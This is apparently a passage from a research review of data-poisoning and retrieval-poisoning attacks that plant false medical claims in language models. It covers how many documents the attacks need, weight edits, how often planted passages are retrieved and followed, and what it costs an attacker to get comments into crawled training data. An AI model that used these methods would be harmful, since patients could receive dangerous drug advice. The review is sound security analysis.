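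This calculation assumes that a model gives true and false statements equal weight. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested that assumption on small models trained from scratch, mostly on mathematics. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then calculated how much probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his software could have generated:

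share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong solution))

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, it showed essentially no preference, scoring 48.8%, or 49.3% when only solutions of equal length were compared.

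When the false rule was in the majority, the model usually preferred it. It chose the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had swapped names consistently, so that France always became Japan. When the original and altered versions were equally frequent, the models did not favour the original.

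This matters for planted claims because an attacker's documents all agree, whereas people who are honestly mistaken about a drug tend to be wrong in different ways, so each error gets less support. In Krestnikov's experiments, which used mathematics problems generated by software, consistent falsehoods did about as well as the truth, and scattered ones did slightly worse. The exception was one consistent error that did somewhat worse than the truth, with the correct solution at 55.6%, and he could not explain why. He also withdrew several conclusions from an earlier version of the paper after adding better controls. He makes no claims about commercial models, and results from mathematics problems may not carry over to pharmacology.

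Churina and colleagues tested 52 facts that are closer to ordinary knowledge. When half the training statements about a fact were false, the models gave the false answer 27% to 33% of the time. Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version, so true answers were at most somewhat more common than false ones. Churina and colleagues write in their abstract that making 50% to 100% of the statements false flipped over 55% of answers, but their detailed results support that figure only when at least 90% of the statements were false.

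When every statement was false, the models began to shift after about 1,000 training steps of four statements each. Spread evenly over 52 facts, that is fewer than 80 false statements per fact. This is a small number, but the models were training on nothing else, whereas in pretraining the same statements would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences.

In the study, well-known, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a large amount of true text protected a fact from being overwritten. A rarely prescribed drug may therefore be no easier to target, even if few accurate documents describe it.

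For factual claims, neither experiment fully separates the effect of the proportion of false statements from the effect of their number. Churina and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed, so adding false statements always meant including fewer true ones. Krestnikov's frequency test also varied the balance between two versions. A direct test would keep the number of false documents about a drug fixed and vary only the number of true ones.

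The Alber result also doesn't quite fit the simple calculation. If the false articles made up about 1% of the vaccine text, a model that matched frequencies should have produced only slightly more falsehoods, but harmful passages rose by almost five percentage points. Most vaccine text doesn't address the specific claims in those articles, so the false share of the text that does was probably well above 1%. Prompting the model with openings about risks and side effects may also have made it more likely to reproduce the planted text.

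Other documents may not directly contradict a misleading text. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on posts about arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, where the misleading claim included an inflated number of arrests. In one test, they kept the number at 24 and changed only the wording. Models trained on the misleading wording still generated claims that arrests had taken place. A planted medical article could similarly attach an alarming interpretation to a correct side-effect rate. Other documents that give the same rate would do little to correct that interpretation.

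### Overwriting what a model already knows

Experiments on finished models give a better idea of how many documents it takes to plant one false claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, on machine-written documents that treated a false claim as true. They tested 24 claims, usually one at a time. Some were invented news, some were plausible technical falsehoods (such as a wrong explanation of why Roman concrete lasts), and some were blatantly false (such as a wrong law of gravity).

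The team tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim. The models typically began to adopt a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens at about 500 tokens per document. With 10,000 documents, the models stated the more plausible claims very consistently, while their consistency on the blatantly false ones kept rising with more documents.

This is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor, or about 2 to 12 times as many tokens. The comparison is loose, because applying a false claim across many questions is harder to learn than a fixed reaction to a trigger. The planted documents also had to overcome what the model had learned in pretraining. But they made up half of the fine-tuning text in the main experiments, and the other half was ordinary web text that the team had not chosen to contradict them. Conditions would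 normally be less favourable for a false article in pretraining.

The effect of planted text depended heavily on how much the claim conflicted with what the model already knew. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the false version of each claim before fine-tuning, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. In medicine, a slightly wrong dose for an unfamiliar drug would presumably need fewer documents than a denial that smoking harms the lungs, even if the corpus discussed both equally often. A count of poisoned documents is therefore of little use without a description of the claim.

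The difference between the number of distinct documents and the number of readings also matters, since a model can process the same document several times. For the more plausible claims, Slocum and colleagues could repeat a much smaller set of documents without weakening the result, as long as the total amount of training stayed the same. For one blatantly false claim, the model affirmed it 80% of the time when trained on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time when trained on 2,000 repeated ones.

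Slocum and colleagues tested whether a text's apparent source affects how strongly a model believes it by changing the people and institutions that their documents mentioned. Real ones, invented ones and none at all led to about the same level of belief. They acknowledge earlier work in which models did learn to favour reliable-looking sources, so the question is not settled. Still, their result gives no reason to assume that a warning in a medical journal would outweigh several false posts.

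Training settings can matter as much as the documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model at three learning rates to accept a false fact when a tag in its input named that fact. At the lowest rate, the model accepted the fact only when the tag was present, but at the two higher rates it also accepted the fact without the tag. An attacker who plants text on the web cannot know the developer's learning rate, so no fixed number of documents guarantees a result.

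### Poisoned patient notes

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so a modest number of examples can make up a large share of the data. Yang and colleagues used 1,200 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. GPT-4 summarised the notes and wrote a sound and a harmful answer for each of three tasks: advising on vaccination, prescribing medicines and ordering tests. The team used 1,000 notes for training and about 200 for testing.

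In the medication task, the harmful answers recommended taking ibuprofen with warfarin. The table compares models tuned on sound answers with models tuned entirely on poisoned ones.

| Model | Dangerous drug pair, sound tuning | Dangerous drug pair, poisoned tuning | Vaccine recommended, sound tuning | Vaccine recommended, poisoned tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 60.2% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
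| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 77.1% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 5.5% | 94.5% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.5% | 91.0% | 95.0% | 1.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B (medical) | 1.5% | 74.1% | 88.6% | 2.5% |

With about 200 test notes, individual rates are uncertain by up to seven percentage points, which is small compared with these changes. The attack also worked on patient summaries from published case reports, which differ from hospital notes in style and content. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently safer. Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the older Llama-2 models, and the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 responded similarly to increasing doses.

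The harmful answers recommended the same two drugs whatever was wrong with the patient, so the models may have learned only to repeat that recommendation. The experiment doesn't show whether a poisoned model would tell a patient that the combination is safe. Whether the model learned a repeated response or a false fact hardly matters to someone who receives the prescription, but it matters when comparing the amount of planted text used here with the amount needed to plant a false fact.

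Yang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of sound and poisoned answers. In every task, adding more poisoned notes increased the effect. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off when about 75% of the training set (750 notes) was poisoned. For vaccines and ultrasound scans, it kept growing. They conclude that attacks on complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poisoned samples than the simpler attacks in earlier research.

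The lack of a trigger in the medical attack may explain why this result differs from the fine-tuning result of Souly and colleagues, in which a hundredfold increase in clean data barely mattered. Their model learned to misbehave only when a trigger was present, so clean and poisoned examples didn't conflict. In the medical attack, the model was trained on some notes to recommend a vaccine and on others not to, for similar patients and with no cue to separate the two. The poisoned share would naturally matter more when examples conflict in this way. The medical experiment can't confirm this, because the training set always had 1,000 notes, so the share and the count of poisoned notes rose together.

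The attacker needs control over the fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker, such as a dishonest supplier, who maliciously tunes a model and distributes it for others to use. They tuned commercial models like GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure tuning service, without access to the original weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that an outsider might also reach a hospital's tuning data through the contractors who help write it, but they note that little research has examined how feasible this is.

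*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* compares poisoned tuning data with direct changes to a model's weights. The researchers started with BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, and tuned one version on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer. They then tried to make it name the wrong treatments. In one example, the attacker wants the model to recommend mesna for pain instead of Tylenol. Mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy and is not a painkiller. The study calls mesna a "trigger word", but mesna is the word the attacker wants in the answer, so this example is closer to planting a false claim than to a backdoor.

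The test set began with 44 expert-written questions and answers, which the team expanded with synonyms to 1,936 pairs. Models tuned on poisoned examples used the attacker's words much more often than clean models did, and their answers read better than those from models with edited weights. The main measure of success is how often the attacker's chosen word appears, which is a weaker test than having a doctor judge the advice. The paper suggests that an attacker could get the same result by publishing some bad data, but the experiment put the poisoned examples directly in the tuning data, so it doesn't test whether public text would end up there.

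### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has the model's weights doesn't need a corpus at all. Han and colleagues changed one medical association at a time by altering a single layer, which holds about 1.1% of the model's weights. In a model with 6 billion weights, that is around 66 million numbers. The method treats the layer as a kind of lookup table, in which one pattern of numbers stands for a drug and another for what the model associates with it. The change takes a simple form that mathematicians call a rank-one update:

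new W = W + u × vᵀ

W is the layer's table of weights, v picks out inputs about the drug, and u pushes the output towards the false association. Most other answers stay the same because the update acts mainly on inputs that resemble v.

The team tested 1,025 false biomedical statements. After an edit, the model was less likely to produce the correct completion and more likely to produce the false one, even when the team rephrased the question. Editing was more successful than fine-tuning on the same statements, generalised better to related questions and changed unrelated answers less. An edit needed only one false statement, while the experiments by Slocum and colleagues used thousands of documents.

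In a further test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the team created 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited model gave a different answer from the original on 36.0% of them. The attack may have succeeded less often than this figure suggests, since a changed answer is not necessarily the one the attacker wanted, or even a wrong one.

Han and colleagues conclude that the false statements become part of the model's internal knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found much weaker effects with a more recent editing method on Llama 3.3. The method often planted one aspect of a false claim without its consequences, and the model tended to abandon the claim when challenged. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. Han and colleagues measured how closely the model's text resembled the false statement, so a model can score well by repeating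 it. Slocum and colleagues asked about consequences of the claim without mentioning it. They were also trying to plant whole stories, which is harder than planting a single association.

A shallow edit could still hurt someone. One of Han and colleagues' examples is an inflated maximum dose of acetaminophen (Tylenol), which can damage the liver. A patient who asks for the maximum dose needs only one number and may never ask the follow-up question that would expose the error. To make such an edit, the attacker has to replace or redistribute the model file, for example by uploading an altered copy to a public repository where a hospital downloads it.

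## How a planted passage changes an answer

An attacker who cannot replace a hospital's model file may still manage to get a false passage into the documents that its system searches. For the passage to change an answer, the retriever has to return it for the patient's question, and the model then has to follow it. If the system returns the k best matches, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(planted passage is in the top k) × P(answer follows it once retrieved)

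Suppose a planted passage calling ibuprofen safe to take with warfarin is among the top five retrieved results for 80% of questions about the two drugs, and the model repeats the claim in half of those cases. The attack then succeeds on 40% of all the questions. Researchers often measure only one of the two probabilities. A reported success rate of 90% may mean only that the retriever returned the passage for 90% of questions, and that nobody checked the model's answers.

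### Why rank matters more than share

Most of the systems in these experiments rank passages by the inner product of two embeddings. The retriever multiplies the question's numbers by the passage's numbers, one pair at a time, and adds up the results:

score(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Real embeddings are hundreds of numbers long, but this example uses two. Suppose the question about ibuprofen and warfarin has the embedding (3, 1) and the corpus contains five passages.

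| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | (3, 0) | 3×3 + 1×0 = 9 |
| Genuine: painkillers and bleeding on warfarin | (2, 1) | 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 |
| Genuine: how warfarin works | (2, 0) | 3×2 + 1×0 = 6 |
| Genuine: ibuprofen for a sprained ankle | (1, 2) | 3×1 + 1×2 = 5 |
| Genuine: fitting a hearing aid | (0, 1) | 3×0 + 1×1 = 1 |

A system that returns two passages gives the model the planted one and the genuine warning. The planted passage makes up a fifth of this corpus. Adding a million passages about hearing aids and other unrelated matters, each with a score of 1, would cut the planted share to about 0.0001% but leave the top two unchanged. Adding just two genuine passages with a score of 10 would push the planted one out. A retriever that returns k passages includes a planted one whenever fewer than k others score higher, whatever its share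 of the corpus.

A larger corpus protects a retrieval system only if it contains more good matches for the question. The risk therefore depends on the number of planted passages rather than their share of the corpus, at least when the attacker knows roughly what people will ask. For false medical claims planted in training data, it is still unclear whether the number or the share matters.

### Five passages among millions

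Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, ran an early test of the whole process, from retrieval to the finished answer. They took 100 general-knowledge questions with short factual answers (such as who wrote a particular song) from each of three public collections. For each question, they had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer and added five planted passages to a corpus of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. The system retrieved five passages per question. Before the attack, it answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

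With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. With GPT-4, the rates were 97%, 93% and 92%. Some of these figures are slightly too high, because software counted any response that contained the attacker's answer, including a few that mentioned it without endorsing it. When the researchers read GPT-4's responses to the first collection themselves, the rate fell from 97% to 92%.

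Zou and colleagues also put the same questions to a system with 21 million passages from Wikipedia. The five planted passages for each question now made up only about 0.00002% of the corpus. As expected from the worked example, the attack still succeeded about as often as before, on 95%, 100% and 94% of the questions.

The team then tested planted passages written either to be retrieved or to make the false claim, but not both. Passages that closely matched the question but made no false claim filled all the retrieved places, yet the model gave the attacker's answer only 2% to 6% of the time. Passages written only to make the false claim filled between 36% and 99% of the retrieved places, depending on the collection, and the model gave the attacker's answer for 57% to 100% of the questions.

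Zou and colleagues say these results show that an attack needs both a false claim and special effort to make the text rank highly. The false claim is clearly necessary, but the case for the special effort is weaker, since a false text on the right subject often reached the model without it. This is arguably the more worrying result for medicine, because people who write ordinary health misinformation know nothing about retrievers. Their texts would probably work less well, though, because GPT-4 wrote each text in the study to answer a particular question.

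The attack had little effect on unrelated questions. When the team asked 1,000 of them, planted passages appeared in the results for 0.3%, but no answers changed. A more elaborate version, for an attacker who has a copy of the retriever, affected 0.4% of the answers. An attacker with a single target would therefore do much better with retrieval than with the poisoned training in the Alber study, where the harm spread to other concepts.

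The attack's success rate fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections when the target was an agent, a system in which the model writes its own search queries and can search several times before it answers. The researchers don't explain the drop, but one likely reason is that the agent's queries differed from the questions they had prepared their passages for. An assistant that runs several searches before answering a patient works more like this agent than like the basic system, so the figures above 90% may overstate the risk for it.

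### Medical questions and medical retrievers

*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* tested retrieval in medicine on a larger scale. The researchers combined three corpora (textbooks, StatPearls and PubMed abstracts) with three retrievers, five sets of medical questions and five kinds of planted content, for 225 combinations in total. They counted an attack as successful if the passage planted for a question came first or second in the results. Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%, and were only slightly lower when the passage had to come first.

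This experiment measured whether planted passages were retrieved and did not examine the answers. Only one of the five kinds of planted content was medical, consisting of invented diagnoses. The others were made-up personal details and three kinds of false general knowledge. A "success" could therefore mean that a question about heart failure retrieved a passage about a Dutch national holiday, which would be unlikely to mislead a doctor. Success rates differed little between kinds of content. The experiment shows that a passage can rank highly for a medical question almost regardless of what else it contains, but it can't show how often a patient would receive harmful advice.

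Planted passages ranked well partly because the genuine ones matched the questions so poorly. The researchers compared the inner product of a question and its five best textbook passages with the inner product of the question and itself, which roughly indicates how a near-perfect match would score. The textbook passages scored only 15% to 28% as high with the general-purpose retriever Contriever, and 45% to 69% as high with the biomedical retriever MedCPT. A short question and a textbook paragraph that answers it are different kinds of text, so a passage prepared with the question in mind can score well above the genuine ones.

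Rates within the overall range differed widely. For MedQA, the licensing-exam questions, the rate was at least 95% in every combination. These questions describe a patient at length and average 177 tokens, so planted content would change the meaning of the whole text relatively little. The paper offers the same explanation for the high rates on PubMedQA, but its own statistics don't support it, so length can't be the whole explanation. PubMedQA questions average 24 tokens, fewer than the 63 of the MMLU medical questions, which had lower rates in most combinations.

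The choice of retriever also mattered more than the paper's summary suggests. On BioASQ, a set of short yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, Contriever returned the planted passage in 58% to 64% of cases and MedCPT returned it in 81% to 99%. MedCPT was more vulnerable on these questions, even though it was built for medicine and a hospital might reasonably expect it to be safer.

Rates hardly changed between the textbook corpus and a PubMed sample about 16 times its size, which again fits the idea that only passages competing closely with the planted one matter. However, for Contriever and MedCPT, 42 of the 50 rates reported for PubMed are identical to those for StatPearls to two decimal places. Such exact agreement is unlikely between corpora with such different contents, and a copying error is one possible explanation. The Wikipedia test by Zou and colleagues is firmer evidence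 on the effect of corpus size.

### When the patient uses other words

An attacker rarely knows the exact wording of a question. One of the medical tests therefore used questions rephrased by GPT-4 and left the planted passages unchanged. It covered the textbook corpus and three of the five question sets. The table gives averages over the three retrievers and five kinds of content, calculated from the published rates.

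| Question set | In the top two, original wording | In the top two, rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU medical questions | 83% | 69% |
| MedQA | 99% | 94% |
| PubMedQA | 91% | 93% |

The paper calls the decrease slight, which is fair for the overall average (from 91% to 85%) but not for every combination of retriever and question set. The worst case for the attacker was MedCPT on MMLU questions, where the rate fell from 81% to 52%. But rephrasing raised the average for Contriever on PubMedQA from 82% to 97%, for no obvious reason. The test left out MedMCQA and BioASQ, the two sets on which Contriever had its lowest rates with the original wording.

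Zou and colleagues also rephrased their questions, and checked the answers as well as the retrieved passages. On their three collections, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93% and from 91% to 79%. So an attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of a question, though knowing it helps.

Both teams used GPT-4 to rephrase the questions, and it tends to produce a tidy sentence with the same content. Patients write less carefully. Someone on warfarin may type a brand name and "blood thinner", misspell one of them and not mention pain. Such a question could be much less similar to the planted passage than GPT-4's versions were, but it would also be less similar to the genuine passages, so the net effect is hard to predict.

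In another experiment, GPT-4 made up 100 questions that doctors might ask, and a planted passage ranked in the top two for about 92% of them. The researchers take this as evidence that attackers can easily anticipate medical questions. But they apparently prepared the planted passages for those same 100 questions. A better test would be to prepare passages for guessed questions and then try them on questions real doctors had asked.

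### One false passage among several

Once a false passage is in the model's input, its effect depends heavily on what share of the retrieved passages are false. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted and recorded how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
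| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One false passage alongside four genuine ones succeeded about half the time, so the model doesn't simply follow the majority. The genuine passages probably counter the false one less than their number suggests. Some of them discuss the subject without giving the answer, whereas every planted passage gives one. For example, four passages about how warfarin works wouldn't contradict a fifth that says ibuprofen is safe.

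Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones, but this weakens the attack only gradually. When the system retrieved 50 passages instead of five, planted text made up about a tenth of the total, and the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

### When the model already knows the answer

A model in these experiments may give a wrong answer because it hadn't learned the correct one and used the only answer supplied, or because it had learned the correct answer but dropped it. To separate these cases, Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, first asked each question without any passages. The 100 questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, some of them about health. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, answered 49 correctly.

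Yigit-Sert then gave the models three passages per question, either genuine ones from Wikipedia or false ones that Llama had written. The measure was how often a model now got a question wrong that it had got right on its own:

override rate = questions known but now wrong ÷ questions known

| Retrieved passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three genuine | 38% | 42% |
| Two genuine, one false | 42% | 48% |
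| One genuine, two false | 46% | 58% |
| Three false | 57% | 56% |

Surprisingly, genuine passages alone (first row) made GPT-4o fail on 28 of the 74 questions it knew. Yigit-Sert suggests that the Wikipedia extracts, which software selected and cut to a few sentences, were sometimes incomplete or slightly off topic. Three false passages raised the number of failures to 42, so by this measure the false text accounts for only 14 additional failures, or 19% of the questions GPT-4o knew.

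This probably understates the harm, because the wrong answers also differed in how assertively they were worded. Yigit-Sert graded each one from 0 for a hedged answer to 2 for a definite one. For GPT-4o, the average grade was 1.607 higher with three false passages than with three genuine ones. Since the scale stops at 2, wrong answers based on genuine passages averaged at most 0.39. So no more than 5 of those 28 were definite, while at least 26 of the 42 wrong answers based on false passages were. The false passages seem to have replaced vague replies with confident falsehoods. This matters because a patient may well act on a confident reply but look elsewhere after a vague one.

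The study is small, and its single author graded the answers by hand. A test across all four conditions found differences too large to put down to chance, but for GPT-4o, the difference between no false passages and one was only three questions. That effect is far smaller than the roughly 50% success rate Zou and colleagues found for a single planted passage, but the two figures measure different things. Zou and colleagues counted how often the model gave a particular wrong answer, on questions it may or may not have known, and they told it to answer from the retrieved text. Yigit-Sert told the models to choose the most reliable information if passages disagreed. That instruction may have helped, though no experiment has isolated its effect.

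Some answers stayed correct even after a model was given three false passages. It still answered correctly when asked whether Harvard University is older than Newton's laws of motion. When asked how many neurons the human brain has, however, it switched from the accepted 86 billion to the 97 billion in the false passages. These are only two examples, but they suggest that a model is easier to mislead about an isolated number, because it knows less that it can check the number against than it does for the order of two events. Many of the facts that matter most in prescribing, such as a maximum dose, are isolated numbers.

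Hospitals add retrieval because guidelines change after a model's training ends, and a passage with a new dose is supposed to override the old one. A planted falsehood is hard for the model to distinguish from a genuine update, since both contradict what it learned. A hospital therefore can't solve the problem of planted passages by instructing the model to favor its learned knowledge. Any setting that makes the model more likely to reject false passages may also make it more likely to reject corrections.

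### Clinical language

The wording of a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. A January 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts that contained false medical claims. Some came from public forums and social media, some were invented cases that doctors had approved, and others were real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. One of the notes advised a patient with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk every day. According to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, the models accepted the misinformation about a third of the time overall, but about 9% of the time when it was in casual language and 46% when it was in a clinical note.

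The researchers put the false claims directly into the prompt, without retrieval, so the model had a 100% chance of receiving them and the study measured only how often it followed them. The result is still relevant to retrieval because most text in a hospital's corpus looks clinical. If the same pattern holds for retrieved passages, a false statement in a discharge summary would be several times more dangerous than one in a forum post.

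Mahmud Omar, who co-wrote the study, told Live Science that models have learned to associate clinical language with authority without testing whether a claim is true. But the models became more sceptical when a claim came with an appeal to a senior doctor's experience or to what everyone knows. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that the sources named in training documents made little difference. The first experiment varied the style of the text and the second varied the sources it named, so the two are not direct opposites.

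Style may not explain the whole gap between 9% and 46%. Live Science describes the claims as identical, but the forum posts and hospital notes were also different kinds of document. A discharge note surrounds its one false recommendation with correct information about a patient, which could make the error easier to miss, whatever the writing style.

### Attacking without knowing the question

The retrieval attacks described so far all require the attacker to anticipate a question. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes one that doesn't, against systems that work with images as well as text. When a doctor submits a scan with a question, the retriever searches a library of earlier scans and returns the most similar ones with their written reports, which the model uses in its answer. The attacker plants pairs of images and misleading reports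 in this library. This requires a sample of the kind of images the library contains.

Chest X-rays look very much alike. This makes it harder for a planted image to outrank all the genuine ones for a given patient, but it also lets the attacker predict roughly what the next patient's X-ray will look like. The researchers planted 40 entries, less than 1% of the library. On IU-Xray, a public collection of chest X-rays with reports, and with CLIP as the retriever, the system retrieved at least one planted entry for 33% of questions when it returned one result, 61% with three results and 76% with five.

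The share of planted entries in the library matters in this attack. When they made up 8% of the library, at least one appeared among the top five results for nearly every question. An attacker who knows the question needs only a few passages close to it, but one who doesn't needs a large enough share of planted entries to cover the range of likely questions.

The researchers also tested five models on yes-or-no questions about the X-rays. They published scores on a scale where guessing gets 0 and perfect accuracy gets 100. The table converts these to ordinary accuracy, where guessing gets 50%. The system returned one result per question.

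| Model | No retrieval | Genuine library | Library with planted entries | Cases where a planted entry came up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 95% | 89% | 81% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 94% | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% or less | 77% | 74% | 60% |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 57% | 86% | 83% | 64% |

The figures for the genuine library are averages over several retrievers, and those for the planted one come from CLIP alone. This may be why Gemini appears to improve under attack. The other results fit the two-step account quite well. If r is the chance that a planted entry comes up, then

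accuracy under attack = r × (accuracy with a planted entry) + (1 − r) × (accuracy with a genuine one)

For GPT-4o this gives 0.33 × 81% + 0.67 × 95%, or about 90%, and the researchers measured 89%. For GPT-5 the calculated and measured values are both 96%.

Performance fell more on harder tasks. When asked to name the type of tissue in microscope images of bowel samples, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku all did no better than guessing if a planted entry was retrieved. These models were not very good at the task on their own and relied heavily on the retrieved example, so they had little knowledge to help them reject a false one. Averaged over all models and tasks, performance fell by 8.78%, though the paper doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points.

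According to the paper, blatant errors in a planted report tend not to work, because models trained on a lot of medical text correct them or refuse to answer. The paper therefore focuses on distortions within the range of legitimate clinical disagreement. Its claim fits the finding of Slocum and colleagues that plausible falsehoods need fewer training documents than absurd ones. But the paper's experiments compare the attack with an older method from outside medicine and never compare blatant errors with subtle ones, so the claim is plausible but untested.

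### Newer models

GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the most recent models in these retrieval experiments. All three date from 2025, and Flash and Haiku are the smaller, cheaper members of their families. The experiments therefore don't measure the success rate against the flagship models in service in October 2026.

GPT-5 resisted planted entries best on the IU-Xray questions, which it could mostly answer without help. On yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR, a larger and harder collection of chest X-rays, its accuracy was 81% with no retrieval, 87% with the genuine library, and 75% when a planted entry came up, though the cases in which one came up may have been harder to begin with.

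GPT-5 was also more vulnerable when it had to write a full report on an IU-Xray image. Other language models judged 85% of its text factually consistent with the genuine library in use, and 69% when a planted entry was retrieved. As with the poisoned training data, a test made up only of yes-or-no questions can miss much of the damage.

A false passage should therefore change a better-informed model's answers less often on topics its training covered well. The advantage would be much smaller for questions about a newly approved drug, a recent guideline change or the details of one patient's history, the kinds of questions for which a hospital most needs retrieval.

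## What an attack costs by each route

An attacker using either training data or retrieved documents has to write the false text, get it into the data, know enough about the target for the text to matter, and wait for it to take effect. Researchers can estimate fairly exactly how much the writing costs. They have only partial estimates for the other three requirements, and almost none for closed hospital collections.

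### Writing the text

Alber and colleagues paid less than $100 for 50,000 false medical articles. At that price, the roughly 2,000 articles in their lowest dose would cost less than $4, and the 40,000 they calculated an attack on LLaMA 2 would need would cost less than $80. Five articles for a retrieval attack on one question would cost about a cent.

Text good enough to fool a careful reader might cost more to produce, but the bixonimania case suggests that an attacker may not need it. Chatbots repeated the condition even though Osmanovic Thunström's fake studies came from a university and a city that don't exist, thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and stated that the entire paper was made up, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

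### Getting it into the training data

Only 3.4% of web pages have comment sections. In an estimate they call HALFLIFE, Graf and colleagues calculate that, for a page picked at random, a planted comment has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

If an attacker needs 250 planted documents in the corpus, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor, they would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider that feasible with automated commenting.

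This figure counts every page the attacker tries, including the roughly 97% that have no comment section, so it measures the work of finding pages rather than the amount of posting. On a page with a comment section, a comment only has to get through text extraction and the filters, and its chance of reaching the corpus is 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0395, or just under 4%. The attacker would therefore post about 6,300 comments to get 250 of them into the corpus.

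An attacker who wants more text in the corpus has to post more of it, because better writing doesn't seem to improve a comment's odds of surviving the filters. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones the filters had rejected, and survival did not rise significantly. This fits their finding that a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it.

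The real cost could be higher. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, only 23% accepted comments from people without an account. If the 3.4% in the estimate includes pages that require an account, and the attacker can use only the open ones, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03% and the number of pages to try rises to about 850,000. This adjustment is uncertain because the two counts come from different samples and Graf and colleagues don't connect them. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected. A real comment would have to stay online until the crawler returned, which it might never do.

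Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, which creates another obstacle for attackers. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of planted text. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of documents, but the random characters used to teach a gibberish backdoor survived in only 1.2%. An attacker planting a false medical claim, which is ordinary prose, would probably need about 50% more documents to make up for the rewriting. The gibberish backdoor, which is the source of the 250-document figure, would need about 80 times as many.

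Buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to plant text in training data, even though an advertising network can place them on thousands of sites without the owners approving each one. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty, because a browser fills them only when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl saves the page before then. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots filled, but usually with content from another site in a separate frame, which isn't part of the page's own text. About 6% of the slots contained text, none of it from advertisers. The test excluded sponsored articles because publishers choose or approve those.

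### Earlier prices for poisoning a dataset

The best-known price for poisoning training data, $60, is for captioned images rather than medical text. It comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). To save space and avoid copyright trouble, the organisations behind the image collections in that study published lists of links, and users downloaded the images themselves. Some of the web addresses had since expired, and a new owner could have swapped the images for everyone who downloaded the collection later. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections. For LAION-400M that is about 41,000 images, at roughly a seventh of a cent each.

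The buyer would have controlled the images but not the captions, so the price doesn't apply to planting false sentences about drugs. Common Crawl also distributes stored copies of pages, so changing a page later doesn't alter the copy. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of such an attack on two of the collections and found none. After their warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets studied began publishing digital fingerprints of the images, which let users reject any file that has changed.

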